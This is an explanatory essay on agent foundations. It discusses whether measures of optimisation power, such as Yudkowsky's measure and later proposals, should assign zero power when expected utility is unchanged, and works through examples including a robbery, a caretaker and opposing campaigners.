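# Should measures of optimisation power assign zero power to actions that leave expected utility unchanged?

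## What is a measure of optimisation power?

A measure of optimisation power quantifies how strongly an agent, or a mindless process, has steered the world towards what it prefers. The idea belongs to agent foundations, a small research field that looks for mathematical definitions of concepts such as agent, goal and preference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, set out the best-known measure in two blog posts in autumn 2008.

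The first post, Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), uses a Toyota Corolla as its example. A Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Very few arrangements of that many atoms would make a vehicle, and most of those vehicles would suit a driver less well than the Corolla does. The fraction of arrangements that would suit a driver at least as well is therefore tiny, and how small it is can serve as a measure of how much optimisation went into the design. The Corolla is optimised but not optimal, since some arrangements of the same atoms would be faster or safer. Yudkowsky wrote of "optimization processes" so that the idea would cover natural selection as well as engineers.

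In 2023, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried to turn the idea of optimisation power into something closer to a mathematical theory, much as Claude Shannon had turned the loose notion of information into a quantity. They listed conditions that a good measure should meet. One of these, the zero condition, is that power must be zero whenever an action leaves expected utility unchanged. Stating this condition precisely requires some terms, mostly from decision theory.

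### Outcomes and distributions

An outcome is one complete way things can turn out. For simplicity, suppose there are finitely many outcomes. The default distribution, p, gives the probability of each outcome before anyone acts. An action a changes these probabilities to the achieved distribution, p_a. If the action makes one outcome certain, p_a assigns probability 1 to that outcome and 0 to every other.

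A measure of optimisation power takes these two distributions, together with somebody's preferences, and returns a number. (*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "optimizing power" for an input, which leaves the distribution unchanged when set to zero.) Specifying the default distribution is harder than it looks. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) allows it to be a belief about what happens either if the agent does not act or if some standard action is taken.

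### Rankings and utilities

Preferences can be described in less or more detail. The less detailed description is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holiday destinations to show how little information a ranking contains. Someone likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. The ranking is the same whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam.

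Gambles can show where Bangkok falls between Amsterdam and Cardiff in the traveller's preferences. We can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and adjust the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. Numbers assigned in this way form a utility function, written u, which is the richer form of preference.

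The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

E(u) = the sum, over all outcomes x, of p(x) × u(x).

The expected utility of the lottery above is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75, the same as Bangkok's, as it should be. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified this way of evaluating gambles by proving that a person chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function if their preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles, and their comparisons never run in a circle. A small enough chance of a bad outcome never rules a gamble out, and a component that two gambles share makes no difference to the choice between them.

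Numbers that represent only a ranking cannot be used to compare gambles by expected utility. The encyclopedia entry gives an example with two gambles, each decided by a coin toss. The first yields an option numbered 2 or 4, and the second yields one numbered 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers express only rank, the top option could just as well be numbered 10. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second gamble would look better.

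A utility function fixes more than a ranking does, though not everything. The traveller's scale could have run from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, in which case Bangkok would get 4, still three quarters of the way up. The new numbers are the old ones multiplied by 4, plus 1, and they represent exactly the same preferences. In general, anyone may replace u by αu + β, where α is any positive number and β any number at all. Because probabilities add up to 1, the expected utility of every gamble then changes from E(u) to αE(u) + β. A gamble that came out ahead still comes out ahead, and two gambles that tied still tie. (A negative α would turn the preferences upside down, so α has to be positive.)

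Utility, like temperature, can be measured on scales with different zeros and units. Because Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both, it isn't meaningful to say that 20 degrees is twice as warm as 10. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales, so if the temperature rose twice as much in the afternoon as in the morning in Celsius, it also did in Fahrenheit. Similarly, an expected utility of 10 has no meaning by itself, but it is meaningful to say that two gambles have the same expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that a measure of optimisation power is very suspect if its value changes when someone rescales the utilities or adds a constant to them, since nothing about the agent has changed.

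### Yudkowsky's measure

Yudkowsky's measure requires only a ranking of the possible outcomes. It counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that occurred, including that one, and divides by the number of possible outcomes. This fraction is the chance of doing at least as well by picking an outcome at random. Optimisation power is the base-two logarithm of the fraction's reciprocal, measured in bits.

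Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the agent gets the second best. Two of the eight, the best and the second best itself, are at least as good as that. Two out of eight is 1/4, the reciprocal is 4, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, so the agent gets 2 bits. It would have got 3 bits for the best outcome and 1 bit for the fourth best. It would have got 0 bits for the worst, since all eight outcomes are at least as good as the worst and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

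The measure uses a logarithm mainly because the probabilities are otherwise too small to work with easily. In his second post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that someone randomly shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Each halving of the target adds one bit, so 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million.

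The words "at least as good" make the measure depend on a preference ranking as well as on probability. Any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has a chance of less than one in a billion, so if improbability were enough, every such run would be a great feat of optimisation. With a ranking, thirty heads in a row scores 30 bits for someone who wanted as many heads as possible, but any sequence scores zero for someone who does not care how the coins land, because every other sequence is at least as good. Whoever assigns the preferences must therefore justify them, since a person could always claim after the fact that some hidden mind had wanted exactly the sequence that came up. Yudkowsky's answer was that attributing a preference should shorten the description of what one observes, or improve the prediction of what comes next, by more than enough to offset the information needed to state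 the preference.

Outcomes are seldom equally likely, and then counting them makes little sense. Yudkowsky already allowed for weighing the outcomes rather than counting them. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel used the default distribution for the weights, which gives the version that the rest of the discussion relies on:

power of outcome x = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as x).

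Minus the logarithm of a number equals the logarithm of its reciprocal, so only the weights have changed. Two bits now means that, by default, there was a one in four chance of doing at least this well.

On this reading, the measure quantifies surprise. Yudkowsky described it as how surprised an observer would be by the event on the hypothesis that no optimisation process was present. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found that odd, because it seems to make an agent less of an optimiser the better one understands how it works. Another replied that an observer who knows the optimiser is there can still calculate how surprising the event would be in a supposed world without it. The reply seems right, but the measure still depends heavily on what that supposed world is like.

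Effort does not affect the score. For this reason, Yudkowsky distinguished optimisation power from intelligence, and suggested in *Optimization* that intelligence could be measured by dividing the power by the resources used. By that standard he judged evolution stupid compared with human engineers, even though it has produced butterflies, which engineers have not.

The other is the size of the gaps between outcomes. Suppose an agent gets the second best of three outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought this should count for more if the second best is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. A measure that uses only the ranking gives both cases the same score, which was one of their main reasons for wanting a measure that uses utilities.

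### From outcomes to actions

So far the measure applies to an outcome that has already happened. An action usually has several possible outcomes with different probabilities, so we need a separate way to score actions.

Yudkowsky sketched one way to give it one. If the agent has a utility function and not merely a ranking, an observer can ask how many of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the plan that the agent chose. The improbability then belongs to the plan, within a space of plans. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took another route and averaged. They scored each outcome by Yudkowsky's formula, weighted each score by the probability of that outcome given the action, and added up:

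power of action a = the sum, over all outcomes x, of p_a(x) × (power of outcome x).

In the eight-outcome example, an action with an even chance of the best and second-best outcomes gets (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 bits. They added the averaging themselves, according to a footnote in their second post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023). Yudkowsky's proposal is now usually compared with its rivals in this form, and "Yudkowsky's measure" of an action will mean this average. It is calculated from two sets of probabilities and a ranking, without using expected utility.

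### The robbery and the job

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* asked readers to compare taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint, for a person who wants to maximise expected income. The numbers used here to calculate the comparison are invented.

A man is out of work. He will end up with no income, with the takings of a robbery, or with a wage, and these have utilities of 0, 10 and 20. His utility function covers income and nothing else, so the victim does not come into it and neither does the man's conscience. The default probabilities are 0.495 for no income, 0.01 for the takings and 0.495 for the wage. His default expected utility is therefore

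0.495 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 + 0.495 × 20 = 10.

Yudkowsky's formula gives each of the three outcomes a score:

| Outcome | Utility | Default probability | Default probability of doing at least as well | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No income | 0 | 0.495 | 1 | 0 |
| Robbery takings | 10 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.99 |
| Wage | 20 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 1.01 |

Suppose he now has two possible actions, both certain to succeed. The first, a robbery, leads to the takings, so its expected utility is 10, the same as his default, and its power is 0.99 bits. The second, a job, leads to the wage, so its expected utility is 20, and its power is 1.01 bits.

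The robbery and the default have the same expected utility whatever scale we choose. For example, if we multiply the utilities by 4 and add 1, they become 1, 41 and 81, and both expected utilities become 41.

On Yudkowsky's measure, the job scores only 0.03 bits higher than the robbery, even though the job raises expected utility by half the distance between the worst outcome and the best, and the robbery doesn't raise it at all. The scores are close because only one outcome, the takings, separates them, and its default probability was one in a hundred. Changing the utility of the takings from 10 to 1 or 19 would not affect either score, because the outcomes would still be ranked in the same order.

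There is also the option of doing nothing, which simply leaves the default distribution in place. Its score is the average of the three outcome scores, weighted by the default probabilities:

0.495 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.495 × 1.01 ≈ 0.51 bits.

So a man who does nothing gets about half a bit of optimisation power. Doing nothing also gets a positive score with other numbers, such as about 1.09 bits when there are eight equally likely outcomes. The average is positive because no outcome has a negative score, and any outcome better than the worst has a positive one as long as the worst had some chance of happening. The zero condition would give zero to both doing nothing and the robbery, because both leave expected utility at 10. On Yudkowsky's measure, the man can score zero only by making certain that he ends up with no income.

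## What does the zero condition require, and why was it proposed?

The zero condition goes back to 2012, when Alex Altair, another writer on agent foundations, objected that Yudkowsky's measure doesn't account for how much better the outcomes a process missed would have been. Altair therefore looked instead at how fast expected utility changes while a process runs.

Altair had two criteria, which *Optimisation Measures* restates. The first is that power should have the same sign as the rate of change of expected utility, so that it is positive when expected utility rises, negative when it falls, and zero when it stays the same. The second is that constant positive power should make expected utility grow exponentially, because he thought it natural for optimisers to improve themselves and so get increasing returns.

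The rate of change on its own meets the first criterion but not the second, since a constant rate gives a straight line. Dividing by expected utility gives exponential growth, but then the sign is wrong whenever expected utility is negative. So Altair tentatively divided by the size of expected utility, ignoring any minus sign:

power = (rate of change of E(u)) / |E(u)|.

For a single action, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel translate this into the change in expected utility divided by the size of the default expected utility. The job in the robbery example then gets (20 − 10)/10 = 1. If we add 90 to every utility, the man's preferences stay the same, but the job gets (110 − 100)/100 = 0.1. If we subtract 10 instead, the formula divides by zero. Altair saw that he needed a fixed zero for utility, and suggested that having no resources might provide one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities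 have no fixed zero. The sign criterion doesn't need one, because rescaling never changes which of two gambles has the higher expected utility.

The October 2014 blog post *What is optimization power, formally?* described Altair's attempt as promising but inconclusive. Its writer suspected that a definition based purely on shifts in utility doesn't explain anything substantive about how a process has power. Altair later argued for defining optimisation by preference orderings. A ranking doesn't determine expected utilities, so on that view his own first criterion can't be stated.

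### The seven desiderata

The zero condition was a late addition to the 2023 project. In May, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* ended with a call for a measure that uses utilities, doesn't change when they are rescaled, and isn't too sensitive to oddities such as the utility of the worst outcome. None of these requirements fixes a zero point. By August the list had grown to seven desiderata, and the zero condition was the fourth.

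In the table, OP(p, p_a, u) is the power of action a, and E_p(u) and E_a(u) are the expected utilities under the default distribution p and the achieved distribution p_a. A second action, b, has the achieved distribution p_b.

| Desideratum | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | OP is continuous in p, p_a and u | Slight changes in probabilities or utilities change power only slightly |
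| Invariance under positive scaling | OP(p, p_a, αu) = OP(p, p_a, u) for all α > 0 | The unit of utility makes no difference |
| Invariance under translation | OP(p, p_a, u + β) = OP(p, p_a, u) for all β | The zero of utility makes no difference |
| Zero condition | OP(p, p_a, u) = 0 whenever E_a(u) = E_p(u) | No change in expected utility, no power |
| Strict monotonicity | OP(p, p_a, u) > OP(p, p_b, u) whenever E_a(u) > E_b(u) | The action with higher expected utility has more power |
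| Averaging condition | OP(p, λp_a + (1 − λ)p_b, u) = λOP(p, p_a, u) + (1 − λ)OP(p, p_b, u) for all λ from 0 to 1 | Choosing at random between two actions has the average of their powers |
| Interesting and not weird | None | The measure gives new insight and has no absurd sensitivities |

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say only that continuity seems reasonable. One reason to want it is that probabilities are usually estimates, and a tiny error in an estimate shouldn't make a large difference to the score.

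The two invariance conditions let people discuss how much someone is optimising a utility function without first choosing a scale. The post originally allowed the multiplier α to be zero, until a reader pointed out the mistake. Multiplying by zero makes every utility function flat, so power could not have depended on preferences. Even with zero excluded, continuity can be required only for agents who prefer some outcomes to others. As α shrinks towards zero, an agent's utilities approach those of an agent who is indifferent to everything, but its score has to stay the same. If continuity held at that limit, every agent would have the same score as the indifferent one.

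The averaging condition comes from the analogy with information theory. In Shannon's theory, each outcome has its own information content, and entropy is the average of these over the distribution. A measure of power meets the averaging condition exactly when it likewise scores each outcome and gives an action the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the man tosses a fair coin to decide between the robbery and the job, his power is then halfway between the scores of those two actions.

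The last desideratum, that the measure be "interesting" and "not weird", is informal. "Interesting" means the measure should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly, so it must not just restate expected utility. "Not weird" was a response to the researchers' own first attempt at using utilities. That attempt sets the utility of the worst outcome to zero, then calculates the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Power is minus the logarithm of that share.

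Suppose the utilities are 0, 4 and 8 and the default probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Two thirds of the default expected utility comes from the best outcome, so achieving that outcome scores 0.58 bits. Adding an outcome with utility −1,000 and zero probability raises the score to 1.99 bits, and the score approaches the 2 bits of Yudkowsky's measure as the impossible outcome gets worse. According to the post, such additions can make the score as low as one likes. Although the score rises in this example, the objection still stands, because an outcome that cannot happen should not affect the score.

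The stated reason for the zero condition is that, together with strict monotonicity, it makes gains count as positive power and losses as negative power, as Altair wanted. Doing nothing leaves expected utility unchanged, so it has zero power. By strict monotonicity, an action that raises expected utility must then score above zero, and one that lowers it must score below zero. Strict monotonicity also rules out the trivial solution of giving 1 to every improvement and −1 to every loss, whatever its size.

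For gains and losses, this reasoning assumes only that doing nothing scores zero. The zero condition also covers actions that change a great deal but happen to leave expected utility the same.

### Doing nothing and gaining nothing

Zero for doing nothing requires power to be zero if p_a = p. The zero condition is stronger, because it requires power to be zero whenever the expected utilities match, however much the distributions differ.

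If there are only two outcomes, one better than the other, the two requirements are equivalent, because expected utility can stay the same only if the probabilities do. With three outcomes, expected utility can stay the same while the probabilities change. In the robbery example, expected utility is 10 whenever the man is as likely to end up with no income as with the wage. This is true of a successful robbery, which rules out both, and of a fair coin toss between the wage and no income. It is also true of every mixture of the robbery and the coin toss, including the default. Requiring zero power for doing nothing settles only the default's score. The zero condition also assigns zero to all the other cases, including the successful robbery, which turns a one in a hundred chance into a certainty.

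Yudkowsky's measure fails both requirements. It gives the robbery 0.99 bits, and it gives the man about half a bit for doing nothing. The second failure is harder to defend, because one could well think that a robbery takes power, but a score that a man gets for staying in bed can't measure how far he has steered the world.

The score for doing nothing also depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. With two equally likely outcomes it is 0.5 bits, and as their number grows it approaches 1.44 bits, the most that doing nothing can score under any default distribution. An error of this size hardly matters for large feats. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a robot tidying a room that would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. The robot scores 11 bits for tidying the room, and leaving the robot out scores only about 0.005. But the robbery and the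 job score only about one bit each, and the man would score half a bit by doing nothing.

Another argument for giving zero to doing nothing comes from sequences of actions. Shannon required the information in two independent events to add up, and *Optimisation Measures* suggests a similar rule for power. If one action takes the world from p₁ to p₂ and another takes it from p₂ to p₃, the power of the whole change should be the sum of the powers of the two steps:

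OP(p₁, p₃, u) = OP(p₁, p₂, u) + OP(p₂, p₃, u).

The paper does not pursue this, although it describes sequences as the most interesting direction for future work. If all three distributions are the same, the rule makes the power of doing nothing equal to twice itself, so that power must be zero if it is finite.

We can easily meet the weaker requirement by subtracting from Yudkowsky's measure whatever it assigns to doing nothing. Doing nothing then scores zero, and the robbery and the job keep roughly half a bit each. The corrected measure still violates the zero condition, since the robbery leaves expected utility unchanged. So the full condition needs an argument beyond the case for a zero point.

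### A derivation of the zero condition

Two of the other desiderata, continuity and strict monotonicity, together imply that any two actions with the same expected utility have the same power. The zero condition then follows if doing nothing has zero power.

Suppose some measure gives the robbery a power of 1 and doing nothing a power of 0. Now suppose another action gives the man a one in a million chance of the wage and otherwise leaves the default in place. Its expected utility is 10.00001, slightly more than the robbery's 10, so by strict monotonicity its power must be greater than 1. The same is true for any smaller chance above zero. But as the chance approaches zero, the action approaches doing nothing, so by continuity its power must approach 0, which is impossible if it stays above 1.

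If the measure gives the robbery less power than doing nothing, we can add the small chance of the wage to the robbery instead. The improved robbery must then have more power than doing nothing, however small the improvement, so continuity fails in the same way. The robbery and doing nothing must therefore have equal power.

The general proof has the same form. Let a and b be any two actions with equal expected utility, and suppose this is less than the utility of the best outcome. Mix b with a small probability ε of the best outcome:

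p_ε = (1 − ε)p_b + ε × (the best outcome for certain).

The distribution p_ε has a higher expected utility than p_a, so OP(p, p_ε, u) > OP(p, p_a, u). As ε goes to zero, p_ε approaches p_b, so by continuity OP(p, p_b, u) is at least as large as OP(p, p_a, u). Swapping a and b gives the opposite inequality, so the powers are equal. If both actions guarantee a best outcome, we mix in a small chance of the worst outcome instead, and the inequalities reverse. The proof doesn't cover an agent who is indifferent to everything, for whom no action is better or worse than another. It uses continuity only in the achieved distribution, so the exception needed for continuity in utilities doesn't affect the proof.

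Apart from that indifferent agent, anyone who rejects the zero condition has to give up continuity, strict monotonicity or the rule that doing nothing scores zero. Giving up only that rule doesn't help someone who thinks the robbery took power, because the robbery and doing nothing would still have the same score, though it would no longer be zero.

Giving up continuity doesn't help much either. We could reserve the scores from 0 to 1 for actions that leave the man's expected utility at 10, with 0 for doing nothing and 1 for the robbery, and give every improvement a score above 1. Even the smallest improvement on doing nothing would then raise his power by more than 1. We also couldn't do this at every level of expected utility. Each level would need its own interval of scores, and because these intervals couldn't overlap, each would contain a different fraction. We can list all the fractions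 one after another, but we can't list all the levels of expected utility. Strict monotonicity therefore forces equal scores at all but countably many levels, even without continuity.

That leaves strict monotonicity, which Yudkowsky's measure does violate. *Optimisation Measures* proves this with three equally likely outcomes whose utilities are 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3 and its power is 0.58 bits. Another action gives an even chance of the best and worst outcomes, so its expected utility is only 2, but its power is 0.79 bits. Subtracting the score for doing nothing lowers both power scores by the same amount, so the second action still scores higher.

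Yudkowsky's measure is an average of fixed scores, so it is continuous in the achieved distribution, at least when every outcome has some default probability, but it isn't continuous in the utilities. Suppose the man gradually becomes less bothered by having no income, so that its utility rises from 0 to 10, the utility he assigns to the robbery takings. The robbery scores 0.99 bits as long as having no income has a utility below 10, then drops to zero at 10, because no outcome is now worse than the takings. Anyone who defends the measure against the zero condition also has to accept this jump or find a way to smooth it.

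MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel were open to dropping the zero condition. The first six desiderata leave room for little except rescaled expected utility, so they looked for one to drop and chose the averaging condition. When a reader asked whether there was an alternative, one of them replied in the comments on *Optimisation Measures* that the invariance conditions should definitely stay, but that the zero condition and strict monotonicity could probably go. Anyone who dropped them would need a conceptual argument about what power is supposed to measure, to choose among the many measures that would then be possible. The commenter who raised the robbery objection had also questioned the two conditions together. The derivation shows that anyone who keeps continuity and gives doing nothing a score of zero cannot reject the zero condition without also rejecting strict monotonicity.

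## Unchanged compared with what?

The derivation of the zero condition assumes that doing nothing has zero power. The formula for this assumption sets power to zero when p_a = p, which is equivalent only if p describes what happens when the agent does nothing. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel note in a footnote to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that p could also describe our beliefs before anyone acts. A third possibility is to compare the agent with chance, since *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the score as the improbability of doing as well by random selection.

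Comparing an outcome with the past and comparing it with inaction give the same answer only if nothing would have changed without the action. For example, someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 has gained the same amount by either comparison if the money would otherwise have sat in a drawer.

### A caretaker

Suppose a caretaker looks after an old building for the winter. He gives a sound building a utility of 10 and a ruined one a utility of 0. The building is sound in autumn, and if he maintains it, it is certain to be sound in spring. If he does nothing, it has a 0.4 chance of surviving. He could also meddle with the roof and the boiler, which would cut the chance to 0.1. If he picked one of these three options with equal probability, the chance would be (1 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3 = 0.5.

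| What he does | Expected utility in spring | Change from autumn | Change from doing nothing | Change from acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains the building | 10 | 0 | +6 | +5 |
| Nothing | 4 | −6 | 0 | −1 |
| Meddles | 1 | −9 | −3 | −4 |

If the default is the building's state in autumn, the zero condition gives the caretaker no power for maintaining it. With either of the other defaults, strict monotonicity makes his power positive. The three actions rank in the same order in every column, so the default affects only where zero falls.

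A caretaker who works all winter and prevents a probable ruin seems to be a counterexample to the zero condition because of the autumn default. That default also gives negative power to a caretaker who stays in bed, as though he had damaged the building. This conflicts with the reason for having a zero point, which was that someone who does nothing hasn't steered the world at all.

Altair's formula, which divides the rate of change of expected utility by the size of expected utility, has the same defect. The building's expected utility stays at 10 all winter, so its rate of change is zero and the formula assigns the caretaker zero power. Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) at one point compares the future without the process to the future after it acts. It then switches to comparing two moments in time and lets the gap between them shrink to zero, so the formula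 no longer includes the world without the process.

Applying the formula to the expected utility of the final outcome in spring doesn't help. An observer who knows that the caretaker is reliable expects a utility of 10 from the start and never has reason to revise that estimate. Nobody with well-calibrated beliefs can expect their estimate to rise, because they would already have raised it. Under this version of the formula, an agent could gain power only by surprising the observer.

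Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) later separated the two comparisons. It defines "relative optimization" as how far a system has moved up a ranking over time, and "counterfactual optimization" as how far that movement differs from the average over a set of starting conditions. Suppose comparable buildings lose 2 bits over a winter on average, and the caretaker's building loses none. Its relative optimisation is zero, but its counterfactual optimisation is 2 bits. The counterfactual score still depends on which buildings we call comparable. If half of them have caretakers too, the average loss will be smaller, and so will the score.

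If inaction is the default, the default changes with time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes constructing it by replacing the agent with a reference agent that always takes a "null action", letting the environment run, and recording the probabilities at each step. If the neglected building has the same 0.4 chance of surviving every winter, and a ruin stays a ruin, its chances of being sound after one, two and three winters are 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064. The caretaker's gain in expected utility is then 6, 8.4 and 9.36. Yudkowsky's measure gives him 1.32, 2.64 and 3.97 bits, or about 1.32 bits per winter. On either measure, his score means little until we say when we are measuring it, and the 2024 post finds no natural choice of date.

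### Acting at random

If we use random behaviour as the default, we don't have to say what counts as doing nothing. A commenter on *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* suggested replacing the agent's output with noise. If an AI can affect the world only through a network cable, we can give every possible signal the same probability and see which futures result. The commenter liked this because it separates optimisation power from physical power. A paralysed person wouldn't score lower for being unable to raise an arm, because random signals from the brain wouldn't raise it either.

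Someone replied in the same discussion that random behaviour can be very destructive: a car with random outputs jerks about and hits things, while a car with no capabilities sits still. The result also depends on how we list the options. The caretaker does slightly better by acting at random than by doing nothing, but only because one of his three options is competent maintenance. If we list two more ways of meddling, each with a 0.1 chance of leaving the building sound, the average chance falls from 0.5 to 0.34. Doing nothing then counts as a gain of 0.6 instead of a loss of 1, although neither the building nor the caretaker has changed.

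Picking outcomes at random is worse than picking actions at random. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) asks what "a million random tries" means. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an example of the problem with simply counting outcomes. Suppose we list one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a vast number in which they break in different ways. Anyone who prefers the laws to hold will then look like a superb optimiser. The commenter concluded that a measure always needs some prior about what would have happened otherwise, and that measures which seem to do without one have a hidden prior.

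The default action could also be a competent one. Yudkowsky observed that people presume a base level of intelligence when they judge a solution, so they give little credit for one that seems obvious. Compared with an ordinary caretaker, who keeps the building sound nine times out of ten, ours gains only 1. This comparison may be the right one for deciding whom to hire, but it doesn't measure how much a caretaker has steered the world, because it would give an ordinary caretaker zero power even though the building would probably fall down without him.

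### Opponents who cancel out

Ann wants the town council to build a bridge, and Ben doesn't. If neither campaigns, the chance of a bridge is 0.5. If only Ann campaigns, it is 0.9, if only Ben campaigns, it is 0.1, and if both campaign, it is 0.5 again. Each assigns a utility of 10 to the outcome they want and 0 to the other.

Ann and Ben both campaign. Each has the same expected utility as if neither had campaigned, so the zero condition assigns zero power to the joint campaign. That seems right for the two together, but it would be odd to conclude that Ann has no power. If she had stayed at home while Ben campaigned, her expected utility would have been 1 instead of 5. Ben's campaign makes the same difference to him.

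So Ann's default has to include whatever Ben would have done if she hadn't campaigned. If he would have campaigned anyway, she gains 4. If he campaigns only in response to her, the chance without her campaign would have been 0.5, and she gains nothing. Zero is a reasonable score in that case, since she could have got the same result by staying at home. Ben still gains 4, because Ann would have campaigned whether he did or not. We can't tell from the result of the vote which default is right for Ann, because that depends on what Ben would have done without her campaign.

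Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI safety, considered opposition for another reason. In 2012 he pointed out that Yudkowsky's measure depends on how achievable a system's goals are. A system whose goal is to compose a brilliant sonnet scores higher than the same system with the goal of composing one in the Andromeda galaxy, although the second could well be more dangerous. He therefore asked what a system's optimisation power would be if humans wanted to stop it, which he called its "opposed" optimisation power. But a powerful system with a nearly unachievable goal would still score very low, so he suggested that the difference between a system's ordinary and opposed power might be a better measure.

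We can apply this to Ann, using changes in expected utility. Without opposition, she raises hers from 5 to 9, a gain of 4. With opposition, she gains 4 if the default includes Ben's campaign (from 1 to 5) and nothing if it doesn't (from 5 to 5). The difference between ordinary and opposed power is therefore 0 or 4, depending on the default. Now suppose nobody reads her leaflets. If the default includes Ben's campaign, she gains nothing with or without opposition, and if it doesn't, she gains nothing unopposed and loses 4 when he campaigns. The differences are again 0 and 4, so in this example we can't use them to judge how strong Ann is.

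### Can anyone specify the default?

All of this assumes a definite answer to what would have happened otherwise. Garrett Baker, who commented on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that it seemed odd for understanding an agent to make it less of an optimiser, worried that nothing would ever be an optimiser to someone who knew everything. Another commenter explained that the world goes only one way, and an observer with all the information knows which way that is, so there is no alternative to compare it with.

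The reply used the example of the room-tidying robot, which scores 11 bits because the room had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. None of these bits comes from uncertainty about the robot. If we learn more about the room and lower the default chance to 1 in 4,096, the score rises to 12 bits, so more knowledge doesn't always reduce measured power.

This answers the claim that the score must shrink to zero, but complete knowledge is still a problem for Yudkowsky's measure. If we were certain that the room would be untidy without the robot, the default probability of a tidy room would be zero and the score would be infinite. According to the reply, we do have to avoid probabilities of zero. Expected utility doesn't have this problem. If a tidy room has a utility of 10 and an untidy one 0, the robot raises expected utility by 10 even when we are certain that the room will be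 tidy with it and untidy without it.

Baker's worry could also be that once we know how the world is, it makes no sense to imagine it otherwise. The reply was that this would count against defining anything with counterfactuals, and that we can use a controlled experiment instead. We set up the messy room, put the robot in and record what happens, then set up the same room again and record what happens without the robot.

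The experiment works well for robots and rooms. It is harder to repeat a town council vote, and impossible to rerun the history of life without natural selection. Even for the robot, we have to decide what "without" means. Altair asked in 2012 whether the optimiser's matter should be gone, or present but not acting, and what would count as a null action. A robot left switched off in the middle of the floor adds to the mess. For most purposes the choice hardly matters, but for a forest fire or evolution it is hard even to say what the options are.

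Even when it is clear what "without" means, our beliefs may not contain the default we need. In *Meaning & Agency* (2023), Abram Demski discusses an example of Yudkowsky's in which a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive in good time. To measure the friend's optimisation power, we might use a driver who turns at random at every junction as the default. Yudkowsky's beliefs don't contain this default, because he believes the friend is trying to get to the airport. To construct it, he has to forget that the friend is an agent while keeping the rest of his beliefs.

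Demski thinks it may be clear how to do this in many cases, but not in general. A procedure for doing it would probably need an "agency detector" to identify what to forget. The comparison is therefore better for checking that something is an agent than for finding agents. This is a serious limitation for anyone who hoped to discover agents by measuring optimisation power, but it matters much less for the zero condition, which is about how to score an agent we have already picked out.

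Altair's 2023 draft suggests finding the optimiser by changing parts of a system one at a time, rerunning it, and seeing which changes destroy the result. This doesn't require us to recognise an agent in advance. But it can mislead, because a change elsewhere might send something like an asteroid into the optimiser. Some optimisers also have no particular location. If we destroyed any one square mile of the earth's surface, life would eventually fill it again, so we can't remove evolution by removing the region that contains it.

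Armstrong objected that a complete description of an outcome includes whether the agent exists. "Tidy room with a robot in it" and "tidy room without a robot" are therefore different outcomes, and every outcome with the robot has a default probability of zero. To say that the robot achieved something that had a 1 in 2,048 chance without it, we have to treat the two tidy rooms as the same. But Armstrong asked what it means for two worlds to be the same apart from the agent, when the agent may have changed almost everything. He thought we would need a way to group detailed outcomes into coarser ones, as the example does by calling rooms only tidy or untidy.

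This would rule out a measure that compares the probabilities of each outcome with and without the agent, unless we grouped the outcomes first. The zero condition compares only two averages, so we need utilities for both kinds of outcome but don't have to match the outcomes one by one. Even assigning those utilities can be difficult if we remove the agent altogether. The caretaker's utility function depends on the building, which can stand or fall without him, but the robber's depends on his own income, and it is unclear what utility he should give to a world in which he never existed. It is easier to leave the agent in the world and suppose that he does nothing.

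Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called specifying the default "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. To build that difference into the default distribution, we must already know what makes tasks hard, which is close to what we wanted to measure. This is a good objection to measures of difficulty, but the zero condition uses only the default distribution's expected utility. Two people can disagree about the probability of every outcome and still agree about which actions score zero, as long as their default distributions have the same expected utility.

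### Which counterexamples remain

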